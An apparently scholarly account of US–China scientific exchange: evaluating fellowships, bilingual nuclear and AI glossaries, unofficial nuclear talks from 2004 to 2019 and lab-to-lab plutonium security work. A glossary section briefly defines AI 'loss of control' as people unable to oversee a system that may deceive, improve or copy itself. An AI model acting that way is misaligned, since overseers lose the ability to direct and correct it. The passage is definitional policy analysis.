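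Some visitors surely left the field, but none of them appear in the table. A physicist who spent ten days at a symposium and then joined a bank would have had no reason to mention the symposium again.

Employers and American hosts also chose people who were likely to do well. Von Hippel has described a similar cluster of successes among students in a class he taught during three years at Stanford. They included John Holdren, later President Obama's science adviser; Ernest Moniz, later secretary of energy; and Thomas Neff, who proposed turning Soviet warhead uranium into reactor fuel. "I don't take credit for any of their subsequent careers", von Hippel said. He thought the protests against the Vietnam War had led so many of them into policy.

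Some scientists educated abroad went on to build nuclear weapons. Chen Nengkuan, a metallurgist who returned to China from the United States in 1955, worked on the detonation of China's first atomic bombs. Yulii Khariton, who had objected to the warhead measurements on the *Slava*, took his doctorate at Cambridge in the 1920s and later ran his weapons laboratory for more than 40 years. Their careers show that time in the West does not by itself make a scientist favour arms control, though neither man had gone abroad to study it.

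Others took up the subject without a year's fellowship in California. Huang Zuwei, a Chinese missile specialist, attended two days of talks with CISAC in Beijing in October 1988 because the American delegation included the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to Medeiros, the talks led Huang to form a five-man research group in the aerospace ministry. Its members spent ten days at the seaside every year presenting papers to each other.

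### How to measure what a fellowship achieves

Medeiros admits that American influence on Chinese research is hard to document, and that most of the evidence is anecdotes and sequences of events that suggest it. No one seems to have followed a group of visitors and compared them with similar people who stayed in their own country. A proper evaluation would have to start before the visitors left home.

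At that point an evaluator would record each applicant's age, post, publications, access to officials and nominator. These records would have shown that Zou already worked for Zhu. The evaluator would then follow both the people the program selected and those it narrowly rejected, who should closely resemble them. A program with more good applicants than places could choose among the best by lot, which would make the comparison fairer still.

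Suppose a program selects 20 people and 10 of them later advise their government. If 8 of the 20 who narrowly missed a place do the same, the fellowship has produced about two extra advisers, not ten. Even this estimate would be very uncertain, because the groups are so small. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions is:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

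Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who became advisers, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With shares of 0.5 and 0.4 and 20 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.16. The 95 per cent margin is roughly twice that, so the true effect could lie between a loss of 21 percentage points and a gain of 41. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take nearly 200 people in each group. Stanford hosted little more than 20 Chinese visitors in almost two decades, so an evaluator would have to combine the records of several programs.

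The evaluator would also need to decide what counts as success. Practical skills are the simplest to check. For example, in the late 1980s the Los Alamos weapons laboratory trained several scientists from the China Institute of Atomic Energy to keep track of nuclear material. An evaluator could ask whether they used the methods at home and whether their inventories became more accurate.

Changes of opinion are much harder to detect. American scientists warned Chinese weapons specialists in the late 1980s about the dangers of putting several warheads on one missile, and an American observer thought the warning had clearly aroused their interest. China later put multiple warheads on some of its missiles anyway. Published articles are also a poor guide to what returning scholars believe, since many of them keep to official positions in public.

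Without access to government papers, an evaluator would have to rely on interviews, perhaps every five years. Interviews are weaker evidence of influence, but they could record whether officials had asked for the visitor's advice, on what subject, and whether the visitor had learned the relevant facts abroad. They should continue for decades. Yakovlev, for example, was in his sixties before he could do much with anything he had learned at Columbia.

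Such records could endanger the people they describe. A file listing what a Chinese scientist had told officials, and which Americans had taught him, would interest the security services of both countries. The evaluator would have to store names separately from answers, publish only totals, and let visitors refuse to take part. Visitors with the most sensitive jobs would be the most likely to refuse, and a foundation would most want to know about their influence.

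## The Chinese–English nuclear glossary and the words that do not match

CISAC and its Chinese counterpart, CSGAC, had interpreters and bilingual members at their talks, but a term could still mean different things to the two sides. In 2008 they published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in both languages. They translated every term, but could not agree on what "limited deterrence" meant and left "strategic stability" undefined. American and Chinese experts on artificial intelligence (AI), who began meeting in 2019, had the same problem and responded by publishing separate glossaries.

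### How the two teams wrote it

The two committees approved the project in April 2006, and CSGAC drew up the first list of terms. In the preface to the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, the team leaders describe long email exchanges and working meetings in September 2006 and March 2007. Reviewers in both countries then checked the text, and the teams settled the final wording in November 2007. A Beijing publisher printed 2,000 copies in April 2008. The American launch followed on 20 November, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008).

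Ming-Shih Lu, who had retired from Brookhaven National Laboratory, led the five Americans. They included Richard Garwin and Alastair Iain Johnston, the political scientist who had asked whether China was learning or only adapting. Tian Dongfeng of CAEP led the Chinese team, and eight of its ten members worked at CAEP or the IAPCM. Those eight included Hu Side and Sun Xiangli, who had written about the test ban debate in 1997. No Foreign Ministry official is named as an author or reviewer, so the Chinese entries probably reflect the weapons institutes' usage better than the diplomats'. On the American side, the National Academies name the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains U.S. nuclear weapons, as the project's sponsor.

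The teams planned to define only about 100 terms. They paired most of the others, such as "nuclear winter" and 核冬天, without defining them, because nobody was likely to misunderstand them. If a term had one meaning in one language but several possible counterparts in the other, they agreed on a common definition, borrowing from international or government documents where they could. If people used a term differently even within one language, they listed the competing meanings.

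"Nuclear weapon" has four definitions. NATO's covers only the assembled explosive device, while Russia's also includes the missile or aircraft that delivers it and the equipment that controls it. If a treaty limited "nuclear weapons" without defining the term, one missile with ten warheads might count as ten weapons or as one.

The teams also printed two accounts of Gorbachev's "new thinking". One emphasises respect for sovereignty and for each people's choice of how to live. The other includes the idea that the Soviet Union could be secure without matching American military power, and mentions unilateral disarmament. The accounts differ because people remembered Gorbachev's policy differently, although the term was easy to translate.

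### Five difficult terms

| English | Chinese | Rough literal sense | What the teams did |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterrence | 威慑 | overawing by force | agreed on a definition |
| limited deterrence | 有限威慑 | overawing within limits | recorded that no agreed definition exists |
| strategic stability | 战略稳定性 | strategic steadiness | paired the terms without defining them |
| transparency | 透明度 | degree of see-through clarity | agreed on a definition |
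| nuclear safety; nuclear security | 核安全 | nuclear freedom from danger | used the Chinese term for both |

The teams defined deterrence (威慑) as preventing an action by making an opponent fear the consequences. They used another word, 威逼, for compellence, which means using threats to make an opponent do something, such as stop what it is already doing. Chinese military writers, however, often use 威慑 for both. Its characters suggest frightening an opponent with a show of power, which may make the opponent give something up as well as hold back.

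Suppose an American and a Chinese expert agree on this sentence: "Each country may station missiles in the region for deterrence." The interpreter translates "deterrence" as 威慑. The American is thinking of missiles that would strike back after an attack. The Chinese expert is thinking of those too, but also of missile launches that would press a neighbour to cancel an order for American weapons. A year later, China fires missiles into the sea near such a neighbour. The American believes China has broken the understanding, while the Chinese expert believes China has kept to it.

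Neither of them lied, but they would have found the disagreement before reporting to their governments if the American had asked whether 威慑 included 威逼. The word can also mislead Chinese readers. When American officials call their forces in Asia a deterrent, a Chinese reader may take 威慑 as an admission that the forces are there to intimidate.

"Limited deterrence" is harder because specialists disagree about it in both languages. The teams noted that in some descriptions it requires the ability to fight a limited nuclear war, inflicting serious damage at each stage of escalation so that the enemy cannot win. In others it refers to France's nuclear force. A Chinese scholar who says that China needs limited deterrence may mean only a small force that can retaliate. An American thinking of the first meaning could go home and report that China is preparing to fight a nuclear war. An American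 who has read the glossary entry would know to ask which meaning the scholar intended.

The teams listed strategic stability, crisis stability and arms race stability without defining any of them. Americans often use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side would gain by striking first or by building more weapons. Chinese officials tend to use it more broadly; the 2025 white paper, for example, included missile defence. If an American proposes a limit on warheads "to preserve strategic stability", a Chinese delegate can agree with the aim and still insist that the United States limit its missile defences first. The published entry does not show whether the teams tried and failed to define the term or thought a definition unnecessary.

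The glossary defines transparency as openness of information, including information about military activities, but does not specify how much information should be open or what kinds. An American who asks for transparency usually wants to know how many weapons China has. A Chinese expert may reply that China's no-first-use pledge already makes its intentions clear. A country with a small arsenal also has more to lose from publishing numbers and locations, which could help an enemy destroy its weapons before it could retaliate.

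The word 安全 (ānquán) caused a problem even in the book's title, where 核安全 stands for "nuclear security". Inside the book, the same term stands for "nuclear safety" in the name of the Nuclear Safety Convention. In English, safety usually concerns accidents, and security concerns theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. If two laboratories agree to hold a workshop on 核安全, the Americans might send specialists in locks and guards, while the Chinese send reactor engineers.

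For nuclear weapons themselves, the teams avoided the problem by using 安全性 for safety and 保安性 for security. They defined safety as the ability to avoid accidents caused by mishandling, ageing or sudden faults, and security as the ability to prevent unauthorised use.

### The same words in AI

The Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 can mean "AI safety" or "AI security". English-speaking researchers often use "AI safety" for preventing accidents and stopping AI systems from acting against people's intentions. They use "AI security" for protecting the systems from thieves and attackers. In Chinese regulation, 安全 can also include control of political content. An American and a Chinese official could therefore both support cooperation on 人工智能安全 while one expects to discuss deceptive AI models and the other expects to discuss hackers or banned information. A translator can prevent this misunderstanding by adding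 a few words, such as "against accidents" or "against theft".

"Secure and controllable" (安全可控) is also ambiguous about who has control. In Chinese technology policy, it has often meant that China should not depend on foreign suppliers who could cut off or tamper with important equipment. In a discussion of AI risk, it can mean that people are able to supervise a system and stop it. A system that runs entirely on Chinese chips might satisfy the first meaning but not the second.

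The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. According to a transcript published by Brookings (2025), participants soon found that they couldn't understand each other precisely without shared definitions. The two sides decided to write parallel glossaries, each giving its own definitions, and published the first versions in August 2024.

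Colin Kahl, an American participant and former Pentagon official, described the result as a shared glossary, according to the state newspaper China Daily. But unlike CISAC and CSGAC, the two sides had not agreed on a common text, and readers have to compare the entries themselves.

In February 2025 the two sides met in Munich and exchanged 20 terms related to AI risk. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that each side then defined nine of them. The Americans added nine terms to their own glossary that March and another in January 2026. None of their definitions is official.

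In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts define "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The causes may include the system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. The experts have a separate entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", in which, for example, governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will make a conflict worse.

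The ordinary Chinese word 失控, literally "lose control", can describe an AI system that escapes human control or a crisis that gets out of hand and leads to war. The nuclear teams used it in the second sense in 2008. If both sides promise to prevent 失控, an American AI researcher may expect tests for deceptive models, while a Chinese military expert may expect a hotline for incidents between drones.

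The two AI glossaries also differ on "meaningful human control" over weapons. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts note that this is not an official military term and take it to mean that people confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. The American definition requires informed operators, enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and a properly tested weapon. Suppose a well-informed operator launches a drone into an area that contains only enemy tanks, and the drone picks its own target. This might satisfy the American definition, but it would fail the Chinese one unless someone confirmed the target before the strike.

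Even people who share a language can misunderstand each other's terms. The American experts define an existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Many AI researchers who write in English use the term only for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

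### What a glossary can and cannot settle

Glossaries work best when a disagreement is accidental. For example, "assassin's mace" (杀手锏) sounds in English like the name of a secret weapon. The nuclear teams explained that the term comes from classical Chinese novels, in which a fighter wins by unexpectedly throwing a metal club, and now means a special skill saved for a critical moment.

The teams also agreed on what counts as a nuclear explosion. Their definition excludes pulsed reactors and experiments that produce energy by compressing tiny amounts of fusion fuel. Under a test ban, two countries that defined the term differently could accuse each other of illegal tests while both believed they were complying. The teams could use physics to draw a fairly clear line, but AI experts have no such line for when people have lost control of a system.

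The National Academies credit the joint work with leading to a glossary that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France presented at the 2015 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. If they are right, the scientists' project influenced governments, although the governments agreed on vocabulary and not on any limit to their weapons.

A shared definition does not restrain anyone by itself. The nuclear teams agreed that the "weaponization of space" includes ground-based weapons designed to destroy targets in space. China had used such a weapon in its anti-satellite test of January 2007, between the teams' two working meetings. The Chinese scientists could accept a definition that covered the test because doing so did not commit their government to stop such tests.

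Governments also write definitions to protect their interests, which can leave loopholes that better translation would not narrow. The Chinese AI glossary repeats a 2022 government paper that lists five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, work without any human control, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that people cannot predict. If a weapon must have all five, an army could escape the ban by adding an off switch. The American glossary cites a Pentagon rule that commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

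The Chinese experts' definition of transparency in AI has a similar escape clause. It requires that people be able to understand how a system makes decisions and uses data, on the condition that transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests". An American negotiator who reads this would understand why China might refuse to disclose something, but would still not get the information.

Sometimes both governments need a vague word to reach an agreement. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué on diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认, which usually means "recognise". If the negotiators had insisted on words with the same meaning, they might not have agreed on a communiqué. Scientists who set out to define every disputed term could reopen arguments that diplomats had deliberately left unresolved.

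The choice may soon arise for AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start official talks. Negotiators could easily agree that AI must remain 可控, or controllable. To make that a commitment either side could check, they would have to specify which systems it covers, who must be able to stop them and how quickly.

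## Unofficial US–China nuclear talks, 2004–2019, and whom the Chinese experts spoke for

Chinese unease about the word "deterrence" also slowed a larger series of nuclear talks, which the US Department of Defense funded from 2004 to 2019. The participants took four or five years to agree on what such basic terms meant. A harder problem for the Americans was that every Chinese participant needed official permission to attend, and they often could not tell whether a remark was the speaker's own opinion or an approved message. The Americans heard several warnings that China's nuclear arsenal might grow, but the talks did not lead them to expect the fields of missile silos that analysts found in 2021.

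### Twenty-two meetings

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, funded the talks. It spent about $5 million on 22 meetings, or roughly $230,000 each, according to Roberts (2020) in *Taking Stock*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants. Roberts attended most of the meetings and worked on nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary when the talks began, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other. The American organisers also hoped the meetings would lead to official talks.

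The talks ran in two series, one in Beijing and one in Hawaii. The Beijing meetings grew from 29 participants in 2004 to more than 80 after 2009. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, organised them for many years with a Beijing foundation that Chinese military officers had set up. The Hawaii meetings, which the US Naval Postgraduate School convened, were smaller and less formal. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VIII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2014) reports 13 Chinese and more than 25 American participants at the June 2014 meeting. By then the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control association was a co-host.

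The Chinese delegations in Beijing included diplomats, university professors, weapons scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), and officers from the General Staff and the military academies. Officers from the Second Artillery, the nuclear missile force, stayed away at first. Around 2009 they began to sit along the back wall without speaking, and later they moved to the table and presented papers. The Americans brought officials from the departments of Defense, State and Energy, as well as retired four-star commanders, and everyone on both sides attended in a private capacity.

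The meetings typically had broad agendas. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro 2015) describes a two-day meeting of about 80 people in Beijing in February 2015. They discussed Russia's seizure of Crimea, the place of nuclear weapons in US–China relations, nuclear security and crisis management, and split into smaller groups to talk about North Korea and Iran. Some of the Americans also met a deputy chief of the General Staff, whom they would otherwise have had difficulty seeing.

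The Chinese participants at first refused to put crisis management on the agenda. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, write that the two sides later agreed to study nuclear crises in tabletop exercises, and that the Chinese spoke more freely when the exercises involved fictitious countries or India and Pakistan. At a critical point in an exercise about North Korea, the players acting as China's leaders avoided saying what China would do and asked what the United States would recommend. They later explained that North Korea would cause trouble for Beijing if it learned that China was discussing a North Korean collapse with Americans.

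In one discussion, some Chinese participants mistakenly believed that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would de-escalate it, because the United States depended on satellites and would have to give up. The Americans told them that such an attack could even bring a nuclear response, and the Chinese seemed incredulous. If Chinese military planners shared the belief, correcting it may have been the meetings' most useful result, but no public evidence shows that the correction reached them.

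### Personal opinion or approved message?

*Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014), a study for a congressionally mandated assessment of China's nuclear programme, found that all the participating Chinese institutes had some link to the national security apparatus. The Chinese government normally reviewed prepared remarks, and Chinese participants said they held coordination sessions before meeting the Americans. The American organisers also consulted the Pentagon and the State Department about what to say, but members of the American delegation often contradicted one another in front of the Chinese.

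From the late 2000s the Chinese experts also disagreed among themselves. Some doubted that China could keep its no-first-use pledge if conventional missiles were destroying its nuclear forces. Some asked whether the pledge applied to Taiwan at all, since Beijing regards the island as part of China. These disagreements suggest that at least one of the speakers had no approved line to follow. However, Wheeler warns that it is difficult and perhaps impossible to tell how closely they matched the debate inside the government.

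When the Chinese experts agreed with one another, their remarks could be easier to interpret. At a separate meeting of academics in Beijing in autumn 2019, several Chinese speakers made what Santoro and Gromoll call concerted and coordinated comments, which were almost certainly meant as a message. They complained about American reconnaissance along China's coast and said it could lead China to change the size of its forces.

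The Americans also listened to private remarks in the corridors, which are better evidence of a personal view when they are inconvenient for the speaker's government. Chinese participants said privately that China had to be wary of North Korea because it did not want another nuclear "enemy" on its border. This was probably sincere, because it was awkward for a government that was defending North Korea in the formal sessions. Chinese participants also regularly stopped Americans in the hallway to warn them that Japan would drag the United States into a war, but they said much the same in the meeting room, so the private warnings may have been part of the official campaign.

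Because many of the same people met twice a year, the Americans could notice when an answer changed. In 2008 they learned that Chinese leaders had reviewed the no-first-use policy and decided to keep it. In 2016 participants reported that the army was working out how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before China could join negotiations. Beijing refused an American invitation to join the talks with Russia in 2020, although the army's work had sounded like preparation for arms control. Wheeler had cautioned in 2014 that it takes time to learn whether a new statement signals a change of policy or is only the speaker's opinion.

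Texts written for Chinese readers are another way to check what the Chinese experts said at the talks. In the early meetings, most of them seemed uninterested in the risk of nuclear escalation over Taiwan. Yet a 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text that Roberts cites, describes preparing for a large war at sea "against the backdrop of nuclear deterrence". That text also needed approval, but it was not written to reassure Americans. Most of the Americans at the talks could not read Chinese, so they depended on the few who could.

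### The general and the professor

Yao Yunzhu, a now-retired major general, was the clearest example of a sanctioned spokesperson. According to Wheeler, her superiors had apparently chosen her to explain Chinese nuclear policy to Americans. She had a doctorate from the army's Academy of Military Science and spoke excellent English. She reportedly helped draft the 2013 defence white paper, and a week after its release she published an essay answering Western criticism of it.

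An American who listened to Yao could be fairly sure of hearing what the Chinese military wanted Americans to believe. This matters most for warnings, such as the Chinese participants' repeated statement that if the United States attacked their nuclear forces, China would fire everything it had left, mainly at cities. A professor's private opinion would be worth little here, because professors do not decide how China retaliates. An approved speaker is also more likely to report the American reply to superiors, as Zhu Guangya's team did every night in 1988.

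But an approved speaker may not know any secrets. Roberts noticed that some of China's technical expertise seemed confined to very small groups, so an officer could honestly deny that a programme existed. Those who do know have the most to lose by talking. Participants with less official standing were not much more open about secrets. In September 2012 a group of mostly younger American specialists asked experts at Beijing universities and think tanks whether China's warhead stockpile was growing. According to Wheeler, none of them would answer.

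As a university professor, Li Bin was freer to propose a bargain than an officer defending current policy, but he had no power to make Beijing consider it. In his essay for Roberts's collection, Li suggested that the United States assure China it would not try to destroy China's ability to retaliate, and that China in return assure the United States it would not seek an equal number of weapons. He called the goal "asymmetrical strategic stability".

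Neither kind of expert seems to have had much influence on whether China would join official talks, the question that mattered most to the Americans. Roberts concluded that the Chinese experts had apparently all advised their leaders to accept President Obama's invitation to such talks, and that the Communist Party rejected the advice. One participant complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". The delegations included generals and ambassadors as well as professors, so official standing did not guarantee influence.

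At an online workshop in September 2020, Chinese participants stressed that their national leadership nevertheless benefited from having experts who could explain American policy. The leaders apparently wanted these explanations more than advice on whether to negotiate with the United States. This gives some support to the view that a well-connected spokesperson makes the better partner, since even an expert who only explains American policy needs access to the leaders. But if a delegation consists only of such spokespeople, foreigners will hear few new ideas and will have trouble noticing when the official position is in dispute.

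### Complaints and the end of the funding

At almost every meeting the Chinese asked whether the United States accepted "mutual vulnerability", meaning that it could not escape Chinese nuclear retaliation and would not try to. Senior American participants acknowledged that this was already an "objective fact", but explained that no president could say so in public because Congress and allies such as Japan would object.

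The Chinese also thought that Americans had failed to understand their objection to missile defence. American officials said the system was too small to stop a large attack of the kind that Russia or China could launch. Chinese analysts replied that China planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with the few missiles that survived, which even a small defence might stop. Roberts wrote that Washington never adjusted its assurances to account for this argument, and that American policy in general had not adapted to what participants learned at the meetings.

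The Americans also had complaints. By 2013 the Obama administration had waited two years for an answer to its invitation to official talks. Chinese participants kept saying that conditions were not "ripe", without explaining what the conditions were. Later they argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. When the Americans warned that placing nuclear and conventional missiles together could cause a fatal misunderstanding in a war, the Chinese answered that American worries confirmed that doing so was wise. The Americans' candid warning may have made the Chinese more committed to the practice.

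The Chinese organisers postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on the army's equipment department and its head. No officers from the missile force attended the 2019 meeting in Hawaii. DTRA ended its support that year, and the Americans gave formal notice in early 2020, after the Chinese failed to arrange another meeting in Beijing. The stated reasons were China's refusal to hold official talks, its growing and secretive arsenal, its slow response to requests for a new round, and the falling rank of its delegates. Roberts adds that the agency wanted to spend the money on talks with allies. Some officials also felt that the United States had to carry out its threat to stop.

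Yao gives more weight to events on the American side, pointing to the collapse in relations after the Trump administration took office. Visas became harder to get, and officials at US airports harassed several Chinese participants, which made others reluctant to travel.

Yao nevertheless called the talks "successful and fruitful", and Roberts thought they had exceeded expectations. Santoro and Gromoll judged them worthwhile for both countries, although the unofficial talks had failed to produce official ones. All four had taken part, and DTRA sponsored Santoro and Gromoll's review. Lewis Dunn, a former American ambassador who also participated, was more critical, writing that the meetings kept returning to the same issues and complaints instead of building on earlier agreements. In December 2022, Santoro concluded in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the question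 of the talks' real impact was "most certainly unanswerable".

### Did the talks prepare Americans for the missile silos?

The silos allow a narrower test, because the meetings left a record of what Chinese experts had said about the size of China's arsenal. On 30 June 2021 the Washington Post reported that analysts had found more than 100 new missile silos under construction in China's western desert. More silo fields were reported later that year. Silos can be empty, so they do not by themselves show how many warheads a country has. But the American Academy of Arts and Sciences put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads in early 2026 and expected 1,000 by 2030.

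Americans who had followed the talks had heard both reassurances and warnings:

| Year | What Chinese experts told Americans | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Leaders would improve the weapons first, because a large increase in numbers would contradict China's "peaceful rise" | Roberts |
| 2012 | China would not build a large force, but would not accept a ceiling either | Wheeler |
| 2014 | The arsenal had no set ceiling and depended partly on American missile defences | Glosny and colleagues |
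| 2015 | China did not seek parity with the United States or Russia | Cossa and colleagues |
| 2017 | American missile defences in South Korea might force China to build up | Santoro and Gromoll |
| 2019 | American military activity near China could lead to changes in force levels | Santoro and Gromoll |

The statements are compatible because China could build many more missiles without matching the American total. Even 1,000 warheads would leave it well behind. The word "parity" may have added to the confusion. Chinese participants had pointed out that the army's official dictionary defines it as mutual vulnerability, not equal numbers. An American could easily have mistaken "we do not seek parity" for a promise to keep China's arsenal small.

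The most specific warning came in Hawaii in 2014. One Chinese participant said that if American defences could intercept 200 missiles, China would need 300, and if they could intercept 500, it would need 600. In both cases 100 missiles would get through, far more than Chinese participants had asked for in the past. These figures leave out the missiles that China would lose in an American first strike. A planner who wanted to include them could calculate:

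missiles needed = (missiles that must get through + missiles intercepted) ÷ share that survives a first strike

To take invented figures, if 100 missiles must get through and American defences can stop 50, China needs 150 to survive a first strike. If half of its missiles would survive, it needs 300 in total, and if only a quarter would, it needs 600. A government that wants only the ability to retaliate could therefore decide on a very large increase. The Americans knew this reasoning, but they could not predict the result without knowing China's estimate of how many missiles would survive.

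The talks also did not point clearly to silos. Participants at the 2014 meeting mentioned hardening as one way to protect missiles, along with dispersing, hiding and moving them, but one participant described submarines as safer than silos or even mobile launchers. An American who relied on that discussion would have paid more attention to Chinese submarine construction than to silo construction in the desert.

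Roberts wrote down his expectations in December 2020, six months before the discovery. He thought China's leaders did not want numerical equality and were expanding their force to stay ahead of American missile defence. He also asked whether they had chosen a different nuclear course. One sign was their continued investment in silos, which are easy targets unless a country plans to launch its missiles before the attacking ones land. He took this evidence mainly from Pentagon reports, Chinese white papers and speeches by Xi Jinping, and the meetings helped him interpret it.

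The Chinese participants may have known nothing about the new silos. Two scientists from CAEP attended the September 2020 workshop, and construction on that scale had probably begun by then, but warhead designers do not need to know where silos will be built. Others may have known and kept quiet, as their jobs required. Secrecy is also part of the Chinese approach to arms control that Wu Riqiang has described. The silos were evidence for Wheeler's 2014 warning that China could conceal whatever it chose to.

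In the talks, Chinese participants explained why China might want a larger force and disclosed that it recognised no upper limit. They did not say how large the increase would be, when it would come or what form it would take. Expecting that information from unofficial meetings meant treating them as a substitute for intelligence. Because the talks had ended by the time the silos appeared, the Americans had no regular meeting at which to ask Chinese officers what the silos were for.

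### Unofficial meetings in 2025 and 2026

A few online meetings took place during the pandemic. Some nuclear contact has continued since then, including the American Academy's round of talks in July 2025 and CISAC's ongoing dialogue. In its winter 2026 bulletin, the academy argued for more high-level Track II talks, which can explore ideas that governments are not ready to propose. But such talks leave out serving officers of the Chinese missile force, whose presence had made the DTRA meetings unusual.

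Santoro recommends that American and Chinese experts go beyond exchanging positions and write joint studies of particular problems, such as how to manage a crisis. He also wants both sides to treat official talks as the goal from the start. He doubts that friendships between experts can do much on their own, since the much older ties between American and Russian specialists did not prevent the collapse of relations between their governments. Joint studies would make it harder for participants to rely on prepared remarks, but that might also make it harder for Chinese experts to get permission to write them.

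## American security investigations of scientific exchange with China

In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories did some of the joint technical work that Santoro now recommends. On 21 July 1998, they opened a model storage room for nuclear material near Beijing, with equipment from both countries. In February 1999, the Chinese began to postpone visits because a US congressional committee had accused China of stealing American warhead designs. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted university scientists over their Chinese ties under its China Initiative. Rules that reflect the same worries now apply to exchanges on AI.

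### Guarding plutonium near Beijing

The lab-to-lab program linked three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, with CAEP and the IAPCM. Some of the scientists had already met through individual visits and the CISAC talks. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, was the program's leading American advocate. He had helped Russian laboratories secure their nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, and feared that China might have similar problems. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that safety and security were "lax or non-existent" at a Beijing institute he visited in March 1994.

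Hecker wanted to start with joint research in basic physics, which he considered the best way to build trust. But the State Department approved only work on arms control and nonproliferation, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's part of the program, explains in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that each country paid its own costs.

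A country can lose plutonium to armed raiders or to an employee who takes a little at a time. Fences and alarms help against the raiders, but catching the employee requires accurate bookkeeping. For a given period, a plant calculates:

unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − known losses − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships out 50 and loses 1 in waste. It should have 89 left. If the staff find only 86, 3 kilograms are missing, which is most of what a warhead needs. Chinese rules from 1990 allowed plutonium-processing plants a standard error of 0.5 per cent. If that applies to the 140 kilograms the plant handled, the error is 0.7 kilograms, and the staff should suspect a theft. With instruments accurate only to 3 per cent, the error would be 4.2 kilograms, and the staff could not tell a 3-kilogram theft from a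 bad measurement.

Busch (2002) doubted in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* that most Chinese plants could take such accurate inventories. He thought they relied mainly on social controls and their workers' loyalty, as Soviet plants had before 1991.

The model room at the China Institute of Atomic Energy was meant to show Chinese officials a better system. China supplied the building, the fence and the instruments for measuring nuclear material. The Americans supplied most of the rest, including motion detectors, locks that recognised the shape of a person's hand, radiation detectors at the doors, tamper-resistant seals and a bar-code inventory. The laboratories planned to install some of these measures at working Chinese facilities, but the program ended first.

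In August 1997 the Americans also held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons scientists help a government decide which nuclear exports to restrict. Eighteen CAEP scientists traveled 28 hours from Sichuan to attend. Prindle quotes one CAEP representative saying of his colleagues' expertise, "the government has to listen to us". The workshop apparently gave the scientists an argument for a larger role at home, though his remark does not show that the government agreed.

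### What each side learned

The United States had gained intelligence from visits long before the program began. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse. Five more Americans visited in June 1990. According to Hecker, their hosts knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis.

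The rock was useful because local geology affects estimates of yield, as at Semipalatinsk. Pan, who is writing a report with Hecker on nuclear cooperation, says that information about the geology and tunnel depth later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic waves from mining in both countries, to help monitors of a test ban tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared the data might reveal the yields of past explosions.

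Visitors to the weapons complex could still miss a great deal. Hecker was visiting CAEP's headquarters the week it exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur, on 7 October 1994, and did not know about the explosion at the time. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang has since identified it as a test of principles for a new generation of warheads.

Hecker believes that the Chinese visitors wanted above all to learn how American laboratories recruit people and organise research. After 1996 CAEP adopted the American method of maintaining weapons without testing, which combines old test data with computer simulation and new experiments. It also set up its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by December 2021. Hecker offers this as evidence that China built its program largely through its own efforts. But his account is unlikely to reassure Americans who worry about China's arsenal, because the visitors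 would still have learned how to run a better weapons laboratory.

The lab-to-lab program itself could not have contributed much to this. At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. The American method was also widely described in published work, and many Chinese scientists had studied at American universities.

### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

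In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee added the weapons laboratories to its inquiry. In 1995 a Chinese man had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with information about American warheads, including details of the W-88, which arms Trident submarine missiles.

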